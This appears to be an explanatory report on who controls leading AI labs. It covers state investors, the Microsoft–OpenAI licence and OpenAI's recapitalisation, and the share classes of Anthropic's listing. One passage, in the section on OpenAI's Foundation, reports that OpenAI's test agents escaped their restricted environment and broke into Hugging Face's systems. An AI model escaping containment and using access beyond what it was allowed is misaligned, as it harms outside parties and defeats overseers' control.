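City governments have also invested in Chinese labs. In March 2025, funds belonging to Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Zhipu, another leading developer. Local governments often make such investments to attract offices and jobs. State money in China can therefore come from investors with different aims, and a city that wants a new research centre may have little interest in the content of a model's answers.

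### France and Japan

Bpifrance, the French state investment bank, has invested in several funding rounds of Mistral, France's leading AI lab. It joined the €1.7 billion round of September 2025, but the size of its stake and any special rights it holds are not public. ASML, a Dutch maker of chip equipment, was the largest investor in that round and received about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee.

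French law also lets the government review and block foreign takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI. If an American company tried to buy Mistral, the government could probably stop it even if Bpifrance had sold all its shares.

Japan has gone further at Rapidus, a company founded in 2022 to make advanced chips in the north of the country. The government invested ¥100 billion and received a golden share that lets it veto important decisions, a power that Bpifrance's stake is not known to carry. The government wants to prevent unwanted buyers from taking control of a company it considers essential, and to prevent the company from abandoning its plans.

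Subsidies probably give Japan even more influence over Rapidus than the golden share does. By 2025 the government had approved about ¥1.7 trillion in support, 17 times what it later invested in shares. Rapidus still needs large amounts of money before it can sell chips in volume, so officials can demand changes when they decide on the next payment. They can also use the promise of more money to persuade Rapidus to do something new, whereas the golden share's veto only lets them block its plans.

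### Decisions, returns and computing sites

| Arrangement | Formal say for the state | Financial return | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf and Singaporean funds in US labs | Small votes at most | Potentially very large | No known right through the shares |
| China's 1% of the ByteDance unit | Board seat and a reported say over strategy | Negligible | None |
| State investors in DeepSeek | Terms unpublished | Potentially large | Possible supply from state telephone companies |
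| Bpifrance in Mistral | Terms unpublished | Depends on Mistral's value | Partner in a planned computing campus |
| Japan in Rapidus | Veto over important decisions | Depends on whether the factories succeed | Chipmaking capacity in Japan |

Of the five arrangements in the table, only those at the ByteDance unit and Rapidus clearly give a state the power to take part in a company's decisions or block them. The state also has this power at Weibo's subsidiary, through a board seat and a veto. All three are domestic companies, and the state's power does not depend on owning a large percentage of any of them. MGX has the biggest known gain but no reported control rights in any of the labs.

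Gulf governments may gain more influence by hosting data centres than by buying shares. In 2025 the US and the UAE agreed on a computing campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, which would make it the largest outside the US. The host government of such a site controls the land and the electricity supply, and its courts have authority over the people who work there.

MGX also plans to develop up to three gigawatts of computing capacity in France with Bpifrance and Mistral, through a venture called Campus AI, as Varghese reported. Mistral will have priority access. If its models lost ground to competitors, the French and Emirati investors could still earn money by renting the capacity to someone else.

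The UAE's leverage as a host is limited because exports of the most advanced chips need a US license. If Abu Dhabi used the campus to put pressure on an American lab, Washington could block exports of the next generation of chips. The chips already there would keep working, but within a few years they would be much less useful for training leading models.

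## Microsoft and OpenAI: shares combined with a technology licence

Microsoft has never had the right to appoint a director of OpenAI. Its influence has come mostly from contracts, which give it a licence to OpenAI's technology, a share of its revenue and a large role in supplying its computing power. The two companies rewrote these contracts in October 2025 and again in April 2026.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation formally controls OpenAI. In November 2023, the nonprofit's directors used that control to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within five days.

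### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Training large models cost more than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their profits. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the company.

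Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and promised much more in later rounds. Microsoft's filings give $13 billion as the amount it promised. It had paid $11.6 billion of that by September 2025, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter*. Fortune (2025), however, put Microsoft's total investment at over $13 billion.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to turn the company into a public benefit corporation. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI changed the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters.

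OpenAI also needed Microsoft's consent, and it could have lost as much as $10 billion if the conversion had not happened by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. This put Microsoft in a good position to ask for a longer licence and other concessions.

The companies announced the new structure on 28 October 2025. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion. The Foundation's 26% was worth $130 billion, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and employees and other investors held the rest.

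The conversion also removed the cap on investors' profits. Suppose an investor's cap had been $100 billion and its claim on OpenAI's profits came to $150 billion. Under the old structure, the extra $50 billion would have gone to the nonprofit, but now the investor keeps it. In return, the Foundation has its own shares and a warrant for more if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

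### How large the stakes are now

Microsoft's percentage stake in OpenAI has fallen. It would have held 32.5% without the funding rounds that preceded the conversion. But the value of its stake has risen because new investors paid high prices for their shares. This effect accounted for most of the $5.9 billion net gain on OpenAI that Microsoft recorded in the nine months to March 2026, according to om.co's *What Microsoft’s 10-Q Says About OpenAI* (2026).

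Microsoft still reported a stake of about 27% on 31 March 2026. Bort, a TechCrunch reporter, gave the same figure after Microsoft published its results for the quarter ending in June. But that figure may not fully reflect OpenAI's latest funding round. Richmond (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's OpenAI Confidentially Files for IPO, Eyes $850+ Billion Valuation* that the round raised $122 billion at a valuation of roughly $850 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, they would make up about 14% of the company, and every earlier stake would shrink by the same proportion.

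| Holder | October 2025 | If the whole $122 billion bought new shares |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% ($135 billion) | 23% ($197 billion) |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% ($130 billion) | 22% ($190 billion) |
| Employees and other investors | 47% ($235 billion) | 55% ($465 billion) |

Investors were due to pay part of the money later, which may explain why Microsoft's reported percentage had not moved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the conversion, valued the Foundation's stake at nearly $200 billion in September. That would be about 23% of the company, so the last column is probably more accurate for the Foundation than the 26% most reports still give.

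The Foundation also has rights to further shares, probably under its warrant. At the end of 2025, these rights were worth $26.8 billion and its existing equity was worth $140.2 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The total made the Foundation the largest charity in the US, as Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) noted.

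Microsoft accounts for its stake under the equity method, which means it records its percentage of OpenAI's profits and losses as its own. Companies use this method when they can significantly influence a business without controlling it. This fits Microsoft's position, although its influence comes more from its contracts than from its shares.

### Microsoft's rights under three sets of terms

| Right | 2019–2024 | October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
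|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | Claim on profits, up to a cap | About 27%, without a cap | Same shares |
| Board | No seat; an observer from late 2023 to July 2024 | No power to appoint directors | No power to appoint directors |
| Models and products | Licence to technology short of AGI, exclusive for some models | Licence through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 |
| Research methods | No separate public terms | Until a panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned in the announcement |
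| Revenue | Each company paid the other a share | OpenAI pays until a panel verifies AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a total cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| Cloud | Microsoft was the only provider | Microsoft lost its right of first refusal but kept some exclusive sales | OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud |
| Who decides whether OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No longer affects the revenue share or the main licence |

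The licence lets Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as its Copilot assistant. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models developed after AGI, but not to its consumer hardware. Microsoft's rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, were due to end earlier.

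The definition of research includes models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but excludes a model's architecture, its weights (the numbers set during training) and the code that runs it. Microsoft has rights to the excluded items through 2032, so it could continue to run and adapt a model it had licensed after losing access to the methods OpenAI used to create it.

Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before OpenAI declared AGI, its models would be subject to limits on computing power, though far above what developers used to train the leading models of 2025.

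The April 2026 amendment made the licence non-exclusive (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft can still use the models, but it can no longer stop rival cloud companies from offering them. Hart and Moore define ownership as the power to exclude others from an asset, so by their definition Microsoft gave up the part of the licence that most resembled ownership.

In February, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the arrangement but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). Two months later, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. New products still appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them.

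In exchange, Microsoft no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure. That share had been 20%, according to The Decoder. Microsoft's shares fell about 3% on the news, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so investors may have thought it gave up more than it gained.

OpenAI still pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, which press reports have also put at 20%. OpenAI's sales were running at about $50 billion a year in November 2026, according to EconoTimes, so the payments could come to $10 billion a year until they reach a cap that the companies have not published. OpenAI owes this money even when it makes a loss, so for now the revenue share is probably worth more to Microsoft in cash than its 27% stake.

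### The clause on artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's original licence covered only technology short of AGI, and the nonprofit's board alone could decide when OpenAI had reached it. The clause was meant to keep an investor from gaining commercial rights over an extremely powerful technology, but it also gave OpenAI bargaining power. Fortune reported that Microsoft worried OpenAI might declare AGI too early.

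The October 2025 agreement required a panel of independent experts to verify any declaration of AGI. This was a sensible change, because OpenAI still had a financial reason to declare AGI early. A verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's exclusive rights, although it would no longer have ended Microsoft's licence.

In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. In April they agreed that OpenAI's revenue payments would be "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026), a software developer, compared the two statements and concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Directions on Microsoft interpreted the change the same way.

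That is true of the revenue share and the licence to models and products. But Microsoft's research rights and the limits on computing power also depended on AGI. The companies mentioned neither in April, so the panel may still have a role in both.

When the clause changed, the nonprofit's board lost the power to cut off Microsoft, the largest investor, from future technology by deciding that OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft would probably have challenged such a decision in court, but even the threat was useful. None of the conditions the attorneys general set for the conversion replaced that power.

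### November 2023: a board with votes but no staff

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work for the company supported the decision. The other two members of the six-person board were Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who resigned the same day. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did.

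Microsoft had promised $13 billion, but it had no board seat and no vote that could reverse the decision. Three days later its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board resigned and reinstated the two men. According to the letter, Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.

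By the night of 21 November, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back under a new board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became the board's chair. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him, and Adam D'Angelo was the only member of the old board to stay.

The old board acted within its powers, and nobody overruled it. The directors gave way because they would otherwise have controlled a company with almost no staff. They had appointed two interim chief executives in three days, but most employees would not work under either. As in Hart's mine example, the right to replace a manager is worth little if the business cannot run without that person.

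The employees' threat to leave was decisive, and Microsoft's offer made it much more credible. A rival could have matched their salaries, but Microsoft also had the computing power they needed and a licence to models they had already built, so they could have stayed together and resumed much of their work. Without the offer, many might still have left, but they would probably have scattered among several companies and had to start again.

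The employees also had financial reasons to want OpenAI to survive. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and a collapse would have ended the sale. Microsoft's claim on OpenAI's profits gave Nadella a strong reason to act, but it did not let Microsoft stop the board.

Altman had to accept an investigation into the events around his dismissal, and he returned to the board only in March 2024. Microsoft received an observer seat, which it gave up in July 2024 while competition authorities were examining the partnership. It said it was satisfied with the new board's progress.

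A similar revolt would be harder to organise today because OpenAI has thousands of employees, and no other company could easily hire them all at once. But Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and the Foundation still controls the company through directors who need the cooperation of its researchers.

### What the attorneys general required

Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. Attorneys General Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California spent about a year reviewing the conversion, and each agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI.

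The fullest public version is the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), a signed agreement that neither side can end alone. It gives the OpenAI Foundation control of the company's board through Class N stock, which carries the sole power to appoint directors. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but they normally have no vote.

As long as the Foundation holds this stock, the company needs its written approval to:

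- change the company's mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N shares
- create other shares that vote on directors, except in some cases involving Class B shares
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Foundation's rights as holder of Class N

The Foundation can also remove directors, but the agreement uses the word "sole" only for its power to appoint them. Other shareholders may therefore also be able to remove a director. If they did, the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

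The conditions on safety are stricter than ordinary public benefit law. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. On other matters, such as prices or acquisitions, they may balance profit against the mission.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

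Suppose OpenAI has a model ready to sell and the committee wants another month of tests because the model is unusually good at hacking. The company must wait, and its directors may not argue that the delay would cost $1 billion in sales. If OpenAI wants to delay the same model because its price is too low, the committee has no say.

Other cases, such as a military contract or a chatbot for teenagers, are harder to classify because they could raise both commercial and safety questions. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how far the committee's approval right extends.

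The Foundation must also give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction of its own rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court, but no power to veto the decision. The Foundation's board could also decide to give up all its Class N stock. The conditions therefore protect the Foundation better against outside investors than against its own directors.

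### Whether the Foundation uses its control

Even some critics thought the attorneys general had achieved a lot. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but "a substantial improvement" over the first plan. Others doubted that the Foundation would ever use its powers. Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called its control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

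Weissman's claim is slightly too strong, because the old board did try to impose its judgment in November 2023. But the attempt failed, which supports his broader concern.

OpenAI rejected much of the criticism. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta, it accused a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations of "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus. It has since argued that the conversion leaves the nonprofit in control and gives it far more money for its mission. The claim about money is clearly true, at least on paper, but the Foundation gave away only about $41 million in 2025. It has said it plans to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026.

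Kolter gave better evidence of control when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that the company had not pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives, but the public does not know which models it delayed, for how long or why.

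The overlap between the two boards is a more serious problem. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, counts 11 directors on the Foundation's board, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. Most of the Foundation's directors are therefore supervising themselves when they oversee the company's board.

OpenAI had promised to appoint a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI until 2021. *OpenAI Report Card* dismisses the appointment as a public relations move. That seems unfair to Christiano, who wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make the risk of losing control of AI acceptably low. Sizov (2026) reported on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that he also joined the safety committee.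 He could have real influence there, even though he and Kolter cannot outvote the other nine directors.

Some of those nine also have business interests that could affect their judgment. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman and D'Angelo own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the agreement with California. Taylor runs Sierra, an AI company that partners with OpenAI. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who became directors in July 2026, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the board decides who qualifies.

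The committee also appears to have few resources of its own. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation, which had hired people to make grants, had staff dedicated to overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may have meant only that the nonprofit does no safety research. Still, without staff, a few part-time directors have to rely largely on what the company tells them.

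An incident in the summer of 2026 showed why this matters. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part in the attack. On 27 June, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that there was no need to stop it. The company restarted its cyber tests on 7 July after repairing a server the agents had crashed. It took about a week to realise its own models were behind the attack.

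The power to halt a release could not have prevented the attack, which happened during testing. The committee also oversees how OpenAI develops models, but it is not publicly known whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the investigation. The committee probably has its clearest influence just before a release, when the company has to bring it a decision. During development, it depends on employees recognising and reporting problems.

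The nonprofit has less formal control than before 2025, as critics say. Its board used to have a duty to put the mission first in every decision, and the nonprofit was entitled to all profits above the caps. But the old structure was weaker in practice than on paper, as Altman's return in 2023 showed. The new one adds a written agreement with California that a court can enforce, which the directors did not have then.

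### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated to it in its early years, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose and Microsoft of helping them. He wanted the court to undo the conversion and remove Altman. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and the judge accepted its finding.

The verdict did not change the rights of Microsoft or the Foundation. It was based on timing, so it did not settle whether the conversion was compatible with OpenAI's mission. The attorneys general can still enforce the commitments they obtained, independently of Musk's case. California has also opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

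### What a stock-market listing could change

In June 2026 OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft filing for a public offering but had not decided when to list (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). A listing would not automatically weaken the Foundation's control. The Foundation would generally have to approve any shares that carry a vote on directors before OpenAI sold them, and OpenAI could instead sell the public shares without that vote.

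Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will survive a listing. The request is reasonable because the contract setting out the committee's approval right is not public. Investors would also want to know about that right, since the committee could delay a product they expected to generate billions of dollars.

A listing would also make it easier for Microsoft to sell its OpenAI stake. The published terms do not require Microsoft to remain a shareholder to keep its licence through 2032 or its revenue share through 2030. In the quarter ending in June 2026, Microsoft gained $3.2 billion on its Anthropic shares and marked down its OpenAI investment by $600 million.

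## Google and Amazon in Anthropic: large stakes without votes

Google and Amazon together own about 28% of Anthropic, roughly the same share that Microsoft reports owning of OpenAI, but neither can vote for directors. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote through the Founder LLC, a company they own, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board.

This arrangement took its present form when Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. The listing gave the co-founders more power and reduced how much money Google could withhold if Anthropic missed its targets.

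### The five classes of shares

Anthropic has five classes of common stock, and the public can buy only one, as Lichtenberg noted. The table is based on Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the prospectus from the day before the company set its share price.

| Class | Holder | General vote | Other powers | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | One vote per share, 49.9% in total | None | Yes |
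| N | Mainly business partners, including Google and Amazon | None, except where the law requires it | Generally becomes Class A when sold to an unaffiliated buyer | Yes |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1%, through a single share | None | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Votes on "certain limited matters" | No |

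The Founder LLC has more than half of the general vote, so Anthropic is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules. This means it can skip some of the exchange's requirements, such as having a majority of independent directors.

The founder share was a late addition. The investment site inter.capital had earlier described the trust as the controlling party. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic wanted to protect its leaders from pressure from outside shareholders. The company asked its existing shareholders to approve the plan the following month. It justified the plan by calling the co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

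### Electing a director

Shareholders elect three of the seven directors in the general vote, and the trust chooses the other four. The co-founders can choose all three general directors even if every other shareholder votes against them. Any Class A shares they own give them more votes than they need. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that two charities have irrevocably given chief executive Dario Amodei the right to vote their shares.

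Before the listing, investors with voting preferred shares elected one director, Yasmin Razavi. That seat is now filled in the general vote, so the co-founders decide who holds it.

The trust loses its board majority when one of its four seats is empty. This was the case in October 2026, when the board had three directors from the trust and three others. Under the charter at the time, the chief executive could break a tie, according to loops, so Amodei had the deciding vote whenever the board split along those lines. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, adds that one of the trust's seats now requires an additional approval. Without it, the trust could again have only three directors on the board.

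The trustees are separate from the directors they elect. The trust has five seats, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a board committee. Neither Google nor the co-founders make that choice. But a group that picks its own successors can become complacent, and outsiders have little way of noticing. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque.

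### Selling the company

Anthropic's board would have to approve a sale of the company before shareholders voted on it. The trust has no shareholder vote, but its four directors could reject the offer at the board stage. If the board accepted, the co-founders, through the Founder LLC, could approve or block the sale without other shareholders' support, assuming a simple majority was enough.

Anthropic's shares closed at $88.91 on 20 November 2026. If a buyer offered $120 a share at that market price, Google would gain about $55 billion from the sale and Amazon about $60 billion, but neither could vote for or against it. If Google's rival Microsoft made the offer, Google would have to rely on its contracts or on competition authorities to block the sale.

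### Changing the trust's powers

In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, a company's board must propose a charter change before shareholders can vote on it. The trust's directors could refuse to propose a change that weakened the trust, so anyone who wanted to overrule the trust would need another procedure.

loops looked for one in the charter that applied before the listing. That charter let shareholders turn the trust's Class T stock into ordinary shares, but only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. loops concluded that any way to remove the trust against its will had to be in the separate trust agreement. Anthropic had said in 2023 that such a way existed. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent.

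In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

The Class E stock is the best evidence for this reading. It gives employees no money and no general vote, so Anthropic must have created it for votes on a few unusual questions. Changing the trust is the most obvious candidate. The rule that co-founders cannot hold Class E stock also fits, because a second group's approval means little if the first group can vote in it.

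How easily the two groups could act depends on the majority they need. If a change to the trust required the employees' approval and two-thirds of the general vote, the Founder LLC's 50.1% would fall about 16.6 percentage points short, and the co-founders would also need about a third of the Class A votes. Some of these could come from shares owned by the co-founders themselves, the charities and employees. If a simple majority of the general vote were enough, the public's votes could not affect the outcome.

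Mowshowitz is probably right that founders and employees could change the trust, but "overrule" overstates their power. Shareholders cannot normally order a company to release a model or cancel a test. If the trust's directors delayed the next version of Claude, the founders and employees could not vote to end the delay. They would have to weaken the trust, replace its directors and wait for the new ones to decide differently. This would take time and would be hard for a listed company to keep secret.

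OpenAI's employees reversed the dismissal of Sam Altman in 2023 by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees would not need to make such a threat, because they could help the founders defeat the trust legally. They could also refuse, which makes them a check on the founders.

However, employees lose their Class E stock if they go to work for a rival, Rijo reports. A researcher who left for another lab because Anthropic seemed careless would lose their vote, while satisfied colleagues would keep theirs. Anthropic understandably doesn't want a competitor's staff voting on its governance, but the rule probably makes the remaining voters friendlier to the founders.

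The founders' advantage may not last forever. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough of them have left.

### How Google's investment grew to $33 billion

Google first invested in Anthropic in early 2023, with about $300 million. Its stake was about 14% in early 2025, according to court documents cited in Dong's Wallstreetcn article *Anthropic IPO最大赢家或是亚马逊*. *Amazon, Alphabet profit from Anthropic’s IPO* (Liyanage, 2026) reports that Google committed up to $40 billion more in April 2026, depending partly on Anthropic's performance. Google paid $10 billion that month and can tie the other $30 billion to revenue targets.

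| Date | Amount | Purpose or condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | About $3 billion | Early investments |
| April 2026 | $10 billion | First payment under the $40 billion commitment |
| May 2026 | About $10 billion | Part of the $30 billion that Google could tie to targets |
| November 2026 | $10 billion | 120.5 million Class N shares, bought alongside the listing |
| Still available | Up to $10 billion | Subject to conditions |

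The May figure is an estimate. Anthropic's funding round that month included $15 billion that large cloud companies had already promised, according to Augment Pulse. Amazon appears to have provided $5 billion of it, which leaves $10 billion for Google. This matches both Zinner's report that $20 billion of Google's conditional funding remained before the listing and Lichtenberg's estimate that Google had invested about $23 billion by then.

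Google's 2026 agreement with Anthropic gave it an option to invest $10 billion at the November listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google used the whole option, which reduced its remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion. Anthropic therefore got half of the conditional money without having to meet the conditions, but it can no longer raise that $10 billion from Google in addition to the listing.

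In October 2026 Dong cited a PitchBook analyst who thought that sales of new shares to other investors had reduced Google's stake to about 5.6%. The prospectus soon showed that it was more than twice that. The analyst probably left out shares that Google could get from convertible notes. Google's stake came partly from such notes, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026).

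### What changed when the price rose to $83

On 17 November Anthropic expected to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each. At the midpoint of $74, Google's $10 billion would have bought 135,135,135 shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The final price was $83, so Google received 120,481,927 shares, almost 11% fewer.

| | At $74 | At $83 |
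|---|---|---|
| Shares Google could buy for $10 billion | 135.1 million | 120.5 million |
| Google's stake in Anthropic | 13.7% | 13.4% |
| Amazon's stake in Anthropic | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Value of Amazon's notes if it converted all of them | $136.2 billion | $152.8 billion |

The higher price accounts for only about a third of the drop in Google's percentage. Most of the rest came from Anthropic selling 155 million more shares to the public than it had planned a day earlier. The stakes shrank again when the banks running the sale used their right to buy another 147 million shares, which left Amazon with about 14.5% of Anthropic and Google with about 13.3%.

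The price affected the two investors differently because Google had promised a fixed number of dollars, while Amazon's notes convert into a fixed number of shares. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* that Amazon's notes gained $16.6 billion in value.

The listing and the private sale to Google and six other companies raised $119.5 billion before fees, and Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion. The $1.5 trillion in many headlines also includes shares that Anthropic may have to issue later, for example to employees and Amazon.

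### Amazon's notes and the 12% cap

Amazon invested about $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025, mostly through convertible notes. In the second quarter of 2026 it added $10 billion in non-voting preferred stock, half of it in each of Anthropic's two latest funding rounds. Augment Pulse puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, which would leave up to $15 billion still to invest. Some of this money depends on milestones, which Rijo reports are based on units of computing capacity, while Google's are based on revenue.

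Amazon's early notes have risen greatly in value. Amazon can convert them at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on when it bought them. Before the listing, it still held $6.2 billion of notes, which could convert into 1.84 billion shares at an average of about $3.37 each. Amazon's notes and preferred stock were valued at about $74 billion in an April 2026 filing, according to Fortune (2026). At the listing price, its shares and remaining notes were worth about $289 billion, though part of the increase came from new money it had invested.

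In November, Amazon converted notes into 293 million Anthropic shares and kept notes convertible into another 1.55 billion. Its agreement with Anthropic lets it convert notes only while its stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive the limit. Its preferred stock also became Class N shares, for a total of 1.94 billion.

Amazon's 14.6% stake can be consistent with the cap because the two percentages use different totals. The 14.6% is Amazon's portion of the shares that existed after the listing. Dong reports that the cap uses "partially diluted" capital, which also includes some shares that Anthropic may issue later, so the same holding is a smaller percentage of that total. If Amazon converted exactly as much as the cap allowed, the larger total must have been about 16.1 billion shares.

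| Total used | Number of shares | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing shares, without those in Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund | 12.4 billion | 15.7% | 14.3% |
| All existing shares, as in the prospectus | 13.2 billion | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Partially diluted total implied by the cap | About 16.1 billion | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Existing shares and all those Anthropic may issue later | 18.1 billion | 10.7% | 9.8% |

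If Amazon had waived the cap and converted everything, it would have owned 23.6% of all existing shares. It lost little by waiting, because the remaining notes gain value along with the share price, much as shares would, and can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap. If Anthropic's shares fell below about $3.37, a drop of 96%, Amazon could convert at a lower price. Amazon is entitled to cash repayment of any notes it has not converted when they mature.

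Amazon can also make room under the cap by selling shares. If it sold 50 million shares to the public, it could convert notes at the end of the quarter to replace most or all of them. The cap limits what Amazon owns at any one time, but doesn't stop it from eventually profiting from all its notes.

Google has an ownership limit too, which press reports in 2025 put at 15%. If its $10 billion purchase had taken it over the limit, Google would have received a note for the excess instead of shares. It received the full purchase in shares, so it was presumably still below the limit.

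### What the non-voting shareholders can still do

Google and Amazon can vote in a few cases. Delaware law generally gives a class of shares its own vote on a charter change that would harm that class specifically. If Anthropic tried to stop Class N shares from gaining votes when sold, Google and Amazon could probably block the change, because together they own most of the class. The class vote protects their investment but gives them no say over which models Anthropic releases.

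Google's shares would gain votes if Google sold them to an unaffiliated buyer. A single buyer of the whole stake would have roughly 8% of the general vote. Moving the shares to a subsidiary would not give them votes, because the buyer must be independent of Google. The Founder LLC would keep its 50.1% in any case.

A large sale by Google could hurt Anthropic even if the buyers never voted. Google owns about 1.77 billion shares, more than the 1.13 billion in the public offering, so selling quickly would probably push down the price. The shares Google bought in November are not covered by a lock-up, the usual promise not to sell for some months after a listing. US securities law still restricts their resale because Anthropic did not register them. Google would also lose money on its remaining shares if it crashed the price, so the threat of a sale is rather weak.

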